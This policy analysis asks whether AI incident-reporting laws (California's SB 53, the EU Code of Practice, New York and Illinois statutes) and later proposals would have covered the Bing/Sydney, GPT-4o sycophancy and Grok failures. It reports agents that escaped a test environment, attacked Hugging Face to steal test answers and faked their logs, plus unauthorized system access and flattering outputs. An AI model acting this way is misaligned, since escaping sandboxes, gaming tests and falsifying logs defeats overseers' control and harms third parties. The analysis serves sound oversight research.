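SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the statute, archived as the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), does not define "discovering". The word could refer to at least three different moments:

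- when the company's staff learn the basic facts, such as an injury and the model's role in it;
- when the company concludes that those facts meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident;
- when the company would have learned the facts if it had been reasonably careful.

The first reading seems best. If the clock started only when the developer reached a legal conclusion, the developer could delay its report by prolonging the analysis. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, which suggests that the Legislature expected first reports to be incomplete.

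The third reading would put more pressure on companies to look for incidents, but the text of SB 53 offers little support for it. The law has no language like that in the federal breach notification rule for health records, which explicitly treats a breach as discovered on the first day an organization would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence.

The Code of Practice is a little more precise. Its clocks start when a company becomes "aware of the involvement of [its] model in the incident". The company therefore has to know that the harm occurred and that its model was involved, but a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

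Under both laws, knowing that a chatbot is misbehaving usually isn't enough to start the clock. OpenAI knew by 27 April 2025 that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, but it would have had nothing to report in the EU until it also had reason to suspect that someone had come to serious harm. If it first suspected this when seven plaintiffs sued it on 6 November 2025, its reports under the Code would have been due by 16 November for the deaths and by 21 November for the nonfatal psychiatric harm, more than six months after the rollback.

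It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. A customer service representative read the complaints about Sydney but did not understand them. Courts often treat employers as knowing what their employees learn through their work, so a court might find that Microsoft knew about the complaints in November 2022. But knowing about a complaint is different from discovering an incident, particularly if the reader could not tell which product the complaint was about.

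In the Bing case, Microsoft knew the most about the failures but probably had no duty to report them. OpenAI, the likely provider of the model, would not have become aware of a complaint just because a user posted it on Microsoft's forum. Its clock would have started when Microsoft told it about the problem or when its own staff saw the news.

### When the reports would have been due

The table treats each episode as a reportable incident with a 15-day deadline, which could apply under either SB 53 or the Code. The Bing entry is based on what Microsoft knew because there is no good record of when OpenAI found out.

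| Possible start of the clock | What had happened | Report due | Situation on the due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 23 November 2022 | A user complained on Microsoft's forum | 8 December 2022 | Two months before the public launch |
| Bing, 15 February 2023 | Microsoft publicly described the problem | 2 March 2023 | Caps on conversations in place for 13 days |
| GPT-4o, 27 April 2025 | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended | 12 May 2025 | Rollback complete for 13 days; two explanations published |
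| Grok, 6 July 2025 | Grok posted an antisemitic reply; no sign that xAI noticed | 21 July 2025 | Bot disabled 13 days earlier; explanation published |
| Grok, 8 July 2025 | xAI observed the posts | 23 July 2025 | Bot disabled 15 days earlier; explanation published |

Except in the first row, the company would have fixed the immediate problem about two weeks before its report was due, so a 15-day report would have come too late to limit the failure. Only a report on the November 2022 complaint could have changed what followed, because it might have led someone to ask about Sydney before Microsoft offered it to the public. However, that is also the case where it is hardest to argue that Microsoft had discovered anything.

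California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is better suited to emergencies. If xAI had judged on the morning of 8 July that Grok's threatening posts put the man named in them in imminent danger, it would have had to alert the police or another suitable authority by the next morning. Grok would already have been offline by then, but a warning could still have helped the man.

The Code gives companies ten days to submit an initial report on a death and has no 24-hour deadline. If OpenAI had determined on 27 April that the update was linked to a death, its initial report would have been due on 7 May.

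### Duties to look for incidents

If the reporting clock starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can benefit from not looking for incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) raise a similar concern about New York's RAISE Act, which they think gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. To counter the incentive not to look, the Code requires companies to look for incidents, while SB 53 does so only indirectly.

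Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires monitoring models after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, checking social media, providing anonymous reporting channels, and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy. Measure 9.1 adds reviewing news and other outside sources.

These measures probably wouldn't have helped the companies notice the failures much faster. OpenAI was already collecting user feedback and found the problem within about two days of completing the rollout. xAI says it was already using feedback from X, which is under the same control. The measures also set no deadline for noticing a problem, so a company with a slow monitoring team could arguably satisfy them.

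Better monitoring could have helped most with Bing, but the Code's monitoring duties are weakest in that case. A company that deploys its own model in a product must monitor the model as part of that product. This would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok bot, but not Bing, which Microsoft ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would still have had to review public sources, but it could easily have missed a complaint about "Sydney", a code name that most people didn't know at the time.

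The Code gives the AI Office another way to learn about a failure that hurt nobody. Companies must give the office a report on each model's risks and update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Measure 7.6 lists near misses as an example of such grounds, so OpenAI might have had to update its report after the GPT-4o rollback even without a known injury. However, the update is due only within a "reasonable amount of time", and OpenAI could have argued that sycophancy did not undermine its case on the risks the report covers.

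SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to monitor their models, but large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer that commits to monitoring in its framework must therefore do it, but the developer largely decides how much to commit to. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published the day before the law took effect, centers on malicious use and loss of control. Antisemitic replies caused by old instructions don't fit easily into either category, though the framework also discusses "societal risks".

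Before these duties took effect, companies showed little sign of having a process for reporting incidents to regulators. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI did describe on-call staff, escalation thresholds and the ability to roll back a model worldwide. These measures help a company stop a failure, but they don't ensure that anyone outside the company learns of it.

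### Reports from the public in California

SB 53 partly makes up for the lack of a monitoring duty by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. This could be useful for injuries, since a user's family may know about a hospital stay when the developer can't.

A public report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, though, and few users could explain how a developer lost control of its model. Cal OES doesn't have to review the report or pass it on to the developer, so the developer's reporting clock might not start.

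The public will learn little about what others have reported. Cal OES's yearly summaries cover only incidents the office has reviewed, and CalMatters notes that they won't show which models were involved. A user who suspects a chatbot has harmed other people too won't be able to check.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a way for people to contact it. Gupta's experience suggests that this isn't enough by itself. She could contact Microsoft, but the company needed someone who would recognize what her message meant.

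### What a report adds once the public knows

The argument against requiring reports on failures like these is that everyone has already heard about them. It is a strong argument against California's form, at least for Grok, because a Cal OES official could have found nearly everything that goes on the form in the newspapers two weeks before xAI's report was due.

It is weaker against the EU's form, because only the companies had the most useful information, which was about causes. Outsiders could see that Grok was posting hate speech, but not that a code change had added old instructions. Microsoft didn't initially disclose that it had tested its chatbot in India, and Matsakis noted that it also hadn't said what it learned there. The Code's required root cause analysis would also have had to cover any failures of the company's safeguards.

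The companies published explanations voluntarily and quickly. OpenAI's longer post came out 10 days before a report would have been due, and xAI's thread came out 12 days before. A report that lawyers had checked closely might well have been less frank.

But a company chooses what to include in a voluntary account, and it doesn't have to answer follow-up questions. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the GPT-4o update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer post doesn't mention this possible cause. A regulator with both accounts could have asked how much of the flattery came from the system message and how much from training.

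On 21 July, ten days after xAI published its explanation, Senator Hickenlooper and other lawmakers were still asking the company what tests it had run before the May and July updates, and whether those tests had shown any signs of antisemitism. Their letter referred to the 4 July update, not the code change that xAI had since blamed. xAI's thread described its testing in general terms, without giving results. The lawmakers could only request answers by 11 August, whereas the AI Office can demand information and fine a provider for a misleading reply.

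If the AI Act's duty had applied and the incident had ended when xAI disabled the bot, the company's final report would have been due 60 days later, on 6 September. The Commission would have had a root cause analysis about two weeks before it sent X questions about Grok on 19 September.

Publicity also gave the companies a reason to explain themselves. They seem much less likely to have published detailed accounts of failures nobody had noticed. A reporting duty is probably most valuable for those failures, but they are also the ones a company can most easily miss.

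### Failures in private conversations

Outsiders noticed Grok's failure quickly because its replies were public. When a chatbot's conversations are private, outsiders see a failure only if a user recognizes it and shares the conversation. A user whose false belief the chatbot has just confirmed may not recognize the failure or share the conversation.

A rough calculation shows how easily a private failure could stay hidden. Suppose one in 500 affected users posts about the experience, each deciding independently. If the failure affects 1,000 people, there is about a 14% chance that nobody posts. If it affects 100, the chance is about 82%. The one-in-500 rate is invented, and the real rate would probably be higher for funny or shocking replies than for conversations about a user's mental health.

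Even when someone posts about a failure, other people may not believe it. Willison wrote that the Reddit user's argument with Bing looked like a prank but was probably real. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, at first thought Gupta's complaint was a hoax. Her post attracted little notice for almost three months, until Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic found it on 20 February 2023, when Bing was already famous. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

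The three episodes involved behavior strange enough for people to share, so they are weak evidence that journalists and users will generally catch what companies miss. A chatbot that gave slightly dangerous advice to a small group of patients might never produce a viral screenshot. Developers can look for such failures by searching private conversations at a scale that outsiders can't, within the limits of privacy law and their own policies.

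### What news-based incident databases can show

Databases built from news reports, such as the OECD's, collect some of what outsiders notice. They help establish that an event happened, roughly when, and what kinds of harm people reported. They can also reveal repeated failures. Microsoft withdrew an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler, and Grok produced Holocaust denial two months before the posts of July 2025. A developer that had studied those cases would have had good reason to test for antisemitism before changing Grok's instructions.

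They are much less useful for measuring how often chatbots fail. A count of news stories doesn't show how many conversations went well, and it depends on what journalists find interesting. Ten stories about a chatbot that produced Nazi-themed content don't mean that it did more harm than a flattering chatbot that nobody wrote about. A year-to-year rise in entries could reflect worse models, more users or more reporters covering AI.

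These databases can be months late. The Sydney complaint was on a public website in November 2022, but a database that relied on news coverage would have had nothing to record until February 2023. Even a well-covered event's date can be uncertain. The date in the OECD's entry for Grok fits the earliest antisemitic reply but not the code change that xAI blamed.

These databases also cannot replace company reports as evidence of causes, because journalists mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. The Code requires companies to consult incident databases, but a database built from news adds little for a company that already follows the news. It may help more with failures at other companies.

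Company reports would fill some of these gaps only if companies recorded incidents in comparable ways. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analyzing AI incidents. They also point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe what goes wrong. The developer has no logs to search, so reports have to come from users and the companies that deploy the model.

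## How the thresholds have worked in 2026 and which changes would catch the three failures

In 2026, regulators had to apply both laws to incidents in which AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems. These incidents were far more alarming than the chatbot failures, and the reports that governments received were patchy. This record helps predict how officials would treat another failure like Bing's, GPT-4o's or Grok's, and it has prompted several proposals to widen the reporting duties.

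### California and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began as a test of its models' cybersecurity skills. In June and July 2026, agents escaped the test environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the test answers, according to Mission Local. They also faked parts of their activity logs. There is no sign that anyone was physically hurt.

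Cal OES concluded that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold. A spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It isn't clear which condition the officials thought was missing. Deception was probably the only category that could have applied, since the other three require harm. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, but the officials may have decided that it did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. If so, they would almost certainly have said the same about flattery, insults or hate speech.

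According to Mission Local, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

There appears to be no public count of the reports that Cal OES has received. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, but gives no figures. The first yearly summary is due in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A count of zero could mean either that no incident qualified or that companies had not reported the ones that did.

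### What OpenAI told the EU and what it left out

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, although the AI Act's definition of a serious incident probably did not cover it. Bastians and Herbosch explain that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice supported reporting the breach because they add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of serious incidents. Neither text is binding, so it is encouraging that OpenAI filed anyway.

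In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Soares reported that OpenAI failed to file a required report for a May incident, which appears to be this one. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Bastians and Herbosch suggest that legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing report. OpenAI may also have felt less pressure to report the RubyGems incident because the Commission could not yet enforce the duty in May and the incident became public later than the Hugging Face breach. A few incidents at one company can't show which explanation is right.

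The AI Office can request information without waiting for a report, as it did in August. This power would be useful after a public failure like Grok's, but less useful after a failure in private conversations, because officials have to know enough about a failure to ask about it.

Some chatbot failures that seem milder than a cyberattack could still be reportable in the EU. The Act explicitly lists a death or serious harm to one person's health, whereas the Commission had to add cyberattacks through guidance. If OpenAI had reason to suspect that GPT-4o's flattery had led to a suicide in the EU, the legal case for a report would have been stronger than it was for Hugging Face. OpenAI would have trouble learning of such a death, though, because it can read its agents' logs but usually can't see what happens to a user after a conversation.

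Grok's posts are a harder case because the duty to report them depends on whether they infringed fundamental-rights obligations, which is doubtful. If OpenAI did not report attempted credential theft, xAI probably would not have volunteered a report on hate speech.

### California's plans for a wider definition

OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, August 2026).

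On 18 September, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, in which he told a state agency to study several changes, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The definition also had to cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. To cover the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, the state would have to drop the injury requirement for at least some losses of control.

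Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each arguably lost control of a chatbot in some sense, but that makes no difference under the current law, mainly because there is no known injury. If lawmakers removed the injury requirement without defining "loss of control", all three failures would arguably be reportable, even if the Legislature didn't intend to cover them.

A narrower definition seems more likely. The order's stated concerns are agents that defeat security protocols and hack other companies, and attempts to make bioweapons. A definition written for those events would probably cover only cases where a model escapes or bypasses a safeguard, which would exclude flattery and hateful posts.

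The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The governor's office summarized it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to the summary, the report recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The summary gives no new definition of an incident, and its examples are models that escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

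The shutdown power would have added little in these cases, since the companies applied their own fixes within ten days of each launch or change. Another recommendation is that the state set baseline standards for *all* AI companies, which could eventually cover models below SB 53's compute threshold. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

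### LawAI's amendments

LawAI has published more specific amendments to SB 53. Four kinds of event would be reportable whether or not anyone was hurt:

- unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, the weights of an unreleased model;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

LawAI chose these because people can observe them. Bing comes closest to matching the list because it disclosed rules it had been instructed to keep confidential. But if ignoring an instruction counted as circumventing a control, companies would have to report every successful "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules. Users probably find jailbreaks constantly, so a regulator would need to interpret circumvention more narrowly.

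The amendments would also cover any death or serious injury to which a model "materially contributes" within one of SB 53's catastrophic-risk categories. After a suicide linked to GPT-4o, OpenAI could argue under the current law that a contributing factor is not a cause. The amendments would remove most of that argument, but OpenAI could still argue that it had not lost control of the model.

LawAI's catch-all is much more likely to catch these failures. Developers would have to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. The addition of public health is important because OpenAI wrote within a week of the GPT-4o rollback that such behavior raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI could hardly have denied that the episode was relevant to public health, though it could still have disputed whether it was material.

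The catch-all fits Grok less well. Threats against one man are a safety matter, but xAI might not have considered them a matter of *public* safety. Its later safety framework also centers on malicious use and loss of control. Bing probably falls outside the catch-all, because Microsoft thought most users would never encounter the problem.

LawAI's proposal deliberately makes reporting depend on the developer's opinion, so that a broad rule does not create legal uncertainty. But a company that doesn't take its own failures seriously would have less to report. To punish a company for not reporting, the Attorney General would presumably have to prove what the company believed, perhaps from internal messages.

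SB 53 currently covers only incidents involving a model above the compute threshold. Another LawAI amendment would require a frontier developer to report incidents involving any of its foundation models. GPT-4o would then have been covered if OpenAI had already trained a larger model that passed the threshold, as it may have done with GPT-4.5. Bing would still not have been covered, because probably no company had trained a model that large by February 2023. A further amendment would require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder for OpenAI to avoid a report by never looking for injured users.

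Finally, LawAI proposes letting Cal OES add new categories of incident by regulation. With that power, the office could have added sycophancy after April 2025 without waiting for the Legislature. That would have been too late to require a report on the GPT-4o update, but it could have led to one on the next such update.

### Near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations, the first of which is to cover near misses. It also recommends covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, and investigating the most serious events independently. Its main examples are agents that broke into other companies' systems.

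The effect of a near-miss rule depends on which harms the law covers. In California, a near miss would usually be an event that almost caused mass casualties, or almost injured someone through a loss of control. The GPT-4o update would qualify only if "loss of control" were read broadly. In the EU, a near miss would include an event that could easily have seriously harmed one person's health, and the update fits that description well. The Code of Practice already defines near misses and requires companies to consider them, so the EU would mainly need to add a duty to report them.

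Grok is harder to classify. One could call the July posts a near miss because xAI disabled the bot before they interfered with rights "on a large scale", the threshold in the Commission's draft guidance. But the idea of nearly infringing a legal obligation is strange, since a company has either infringed it or not.

Bastians and Herbosch support a narrower EU rule that would count a near miss only if it indicated a material increase in the model's systemic risk. They also want the reporting duty to cover increases in other systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI could reply that it restored the old version within days, so any increase was brief. A regulator might answer that the update revealed a lasting weakness in how OpenAI trained and tested its models.

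GovAI's last recommendation is that developers make plans to fix failures, that somebody check whether they carry out those plans, and that the whole industry learn from the failures. Grok's history especially supports the checks, because publishing a lesson or a promise evidently wasn't enough. Microsoft had publicly explained in February 2023 that Bing sometimes copied its users' tone, yet Grok's old instructions told it to do that. xAI had also promised stricter review of Grok's prompts less than two months before the July posts.

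*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks so that later policy can be better informed. It says California will need to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". Its examples of documented risks are models that exploited software vulnerabilities or gained access to outside databases. It remains unclear whether GPT-4o's flattery counts as "serious", but evidence about a harm is hard to collect if nobody has to report it.

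AI companies tend to frame the problem similarly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Microsoft. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* discusses misuse in biology and cybersecurity, autonomous action and loss of control.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories, so their laws would give the same results for all three chatbots. They differ from SB 53 mainly in how quickly developers must report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. Both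 are clearer than SB 53's undefined "discovering", and the Illinois test especially makes it hard for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its legal analysis.

Even with a 72-hour deadline, the companies would have acted before their reports were due. If each failure had been reportable, the Bing report would have been due on 18 February 2023, a day after Microsoft first capped conversations. OpenAI's would have been due on 30 April 2025, about a day after the rollback finished, and xAI's on 11 July, three days after it disabled the bot. The shorter deadline would still have let officials ask questions while the engineers' memories were fresh and the logs were recent.

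Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors must check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which has to cover how it identifies critical safety incidents. An audit could therefore reveal that a company has no working process for identifying these incidents, but it would not have to examine whether the company notices flattery by its models.

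New York's original bill defined "safety incident" differently. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the term included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a technical or administrative control. The quoted phrase describes Bing well, since the chatbot kept declaring its love while Kevin Roose asked it to stop. The failure of a control could describe what happened at xAI, whose controls did not prevent old instructions from returning.

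Neither failure would have been reportable, though, because the original bill also required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant roughly mass casualties or enormous damage. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, used a very similar list and condition, so it would not have covered these chatbot failures either. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and he may be right.

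New York dropped its own definition before its law took effect. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the state "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Other states that want similar rules can now copy the text, which makes it more likely that California's omissions will spread.

### The attorneys general's letter on sycophancy

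In December 2025, a large bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs from chatbots. They asked the companies to treat these outputs somewhat like data breaches, by publishing procedures for detecting and responding to them and notifying users exposed to potentially harmful ones.

This is the only one of these proposals written with a failure like GPT-4o's in mind. Unlike a report to government, it could reach someone who still believes what the chatbot told them. A notice to all 500 million weekly users would do little good, but OpenAI could have written to people whose conversations showed signs of delusion while the update was live. To find them, it would have had to search very private conversations, and some users might have found the notice upsetting.

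The letter was a request and created no legal duty to report failures to a regulator. It would also have done little about Grok's antisemitic posts, which were not flattering or delusional in the ordinary sense. Bing is a less clear case, because a chatbot that says it loves a user or has spied on people through their webcams is arguably producing delusional output.

### How the proposals would apply to each failure

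The table assumes that the law covers the company and its model. It leaves out the recommendations that are too general to test.

| Law or proposal | Bing | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois laws | No | Probably not | No |
| New York's original bill | No: no increased risk of critical harm | No: same reason | No: same reason |
| Loss of control without injury, as the executive order implies | Only on a broad definition | Only on a broad definition | Only on a broad definition |
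| LawAI's four observable events | Probably not | No | No |
| LawAI's catch-all | Probably not | Probably | Arguable |
| GovAI's near misses, added to SB 53 | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |
| GovAI's near misses, added to the EU duty | Probably not | Probably | Arguable |
| Attorneys general's letter (notice to users) | Arguable | Yes | No |

Most of the current proposals respond to agents that escape and attack computer systems, so they would do little about flattery or hate speech. The exceptions are LawAI's catch-all and a near-miss rule in the EU, and both would probably have caught GPT-4o. No proposal would clearly have caught Grok, even though its failure was the most public of the three and did the most visible harm to other people.

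### Reasons to leave such failures out

One reason is that officials could receive too many reports. Suppose Cal OES received 2,000 reports a year about unpleasant chatbot behavior and five about stolen weights or escaped agents (both numbers are invented). An official who read them in order would find about one urgent report in every 400. Bommasani and colleagues warned about this problem in other fields. Separate forms and queues for the two kinds of report would solve much of it, but the longer queue would be useful only if someone read it.

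Free speech protections are a bigger obstacle to reporting requirements in the United States. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. A law that made xAI report "antisemitic" output could face a similar challenge, since xAI would have to decide what counts as antisemitic.

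A report limited to facts would be easier to defend. xAI could state when it changed Grok's instructions, when it disabled the bot and how many posts it deleted, without judging the posts. But a court might still object if the law required a report only when the posts expressed a disfavored opinion.

Other laws already cover some of the harm. Families are suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, and the European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. But these laws work slowly and mostly don't target sudden changes in a chatbot's behavior. The number of crisis referrals could even fall after a sycophantic update if the chatbot began agreeing with distressed users instead of referring them to help.

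The case for exclusion is strongest for Bing, because the harm was slight, Microsoft publicly explained the problem within about a week of launch, and relatively few people had access. The case is weaker for GPT-4o, because hundreds of millions of people used the model each week and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had hurt them.

### A lighter report

Legislators can set up reporting for chatbot flattery without treating it as seriously as a bioweapon. Dixon and Frase (2025) build on their earlier proposal for a hybrid system of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in *AI Incidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, such as finding new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for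 insurance. A short report on an unusual failure could serve these purposes even if the failure wasn't catastrophic.

The difficult part is choosing what triggers the report. A trigger based on content, such as "harmful flattery", would be vague and would raise the speech objections. A trigger based on injury would miss harm that the company cannot see. The trigger could instead be the company's own emergency response, with a short report required whenever it withdrew a model, disabled a chatbot or imposed an urgent restriction because of unintended behavior toward the public.

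Microsoft's caps, OpenAI's rollback and xAI's shutdown of its bot all meet that test. Each was an observable event with a clear date, which is the kind of trigger LawAI prefers, and a company could tell whether it had happened without legal advice.

The report could be a single page covering when the failure began and ended, how many people used the chatbot during that time, what the company changed, what it thinks the cause was, and whether it looked for people who had been hurt. The last item would have filled the most important gap in OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update. Companies could file these reports quarterly, since the emergency would already be over.

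For this to work, the duty would have to fall on the company that runs the chatbot, which in Bing's case was Microsoft, not OpenAI. A threshold based on number of users would also make more sense than one based on training compute, because a model trained with too little compute to fall under SB 53, as GPT-4o probably was, can still give flattering answers to hundreds of millions of people.

A company might avoid a report by leaving a bad version running for another week and correcting it in a routine update instead of an emergency fix. This risk seems fairly small if the report is short, confidential and not an admission of fault, because public embarrassment already gives companies a much stronger reason to act quickly than the report gives them to wait. Safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly, would reduce the risk further, and GovAI recommends piloting them.

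A more serious limitation is that the trigger works only after a company has noticed the failure. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney in November 2022 did not lead to a fix, so it would not have triggered a report. Monitoring for abnormal rises in a known harm, as Gomez and colleagues propose, could catch some of these cases, but it would cost more and intrude more on private conversations.

California's reporting portal belongs to Cal OES's cybersecurity center, which is a sensible place to report stolen weights or an escaped agent. Its staff may be less able to judge whether a chatbot is worsening users' delusions, and a public health or consumer protection agency might be better suited to review those reports.
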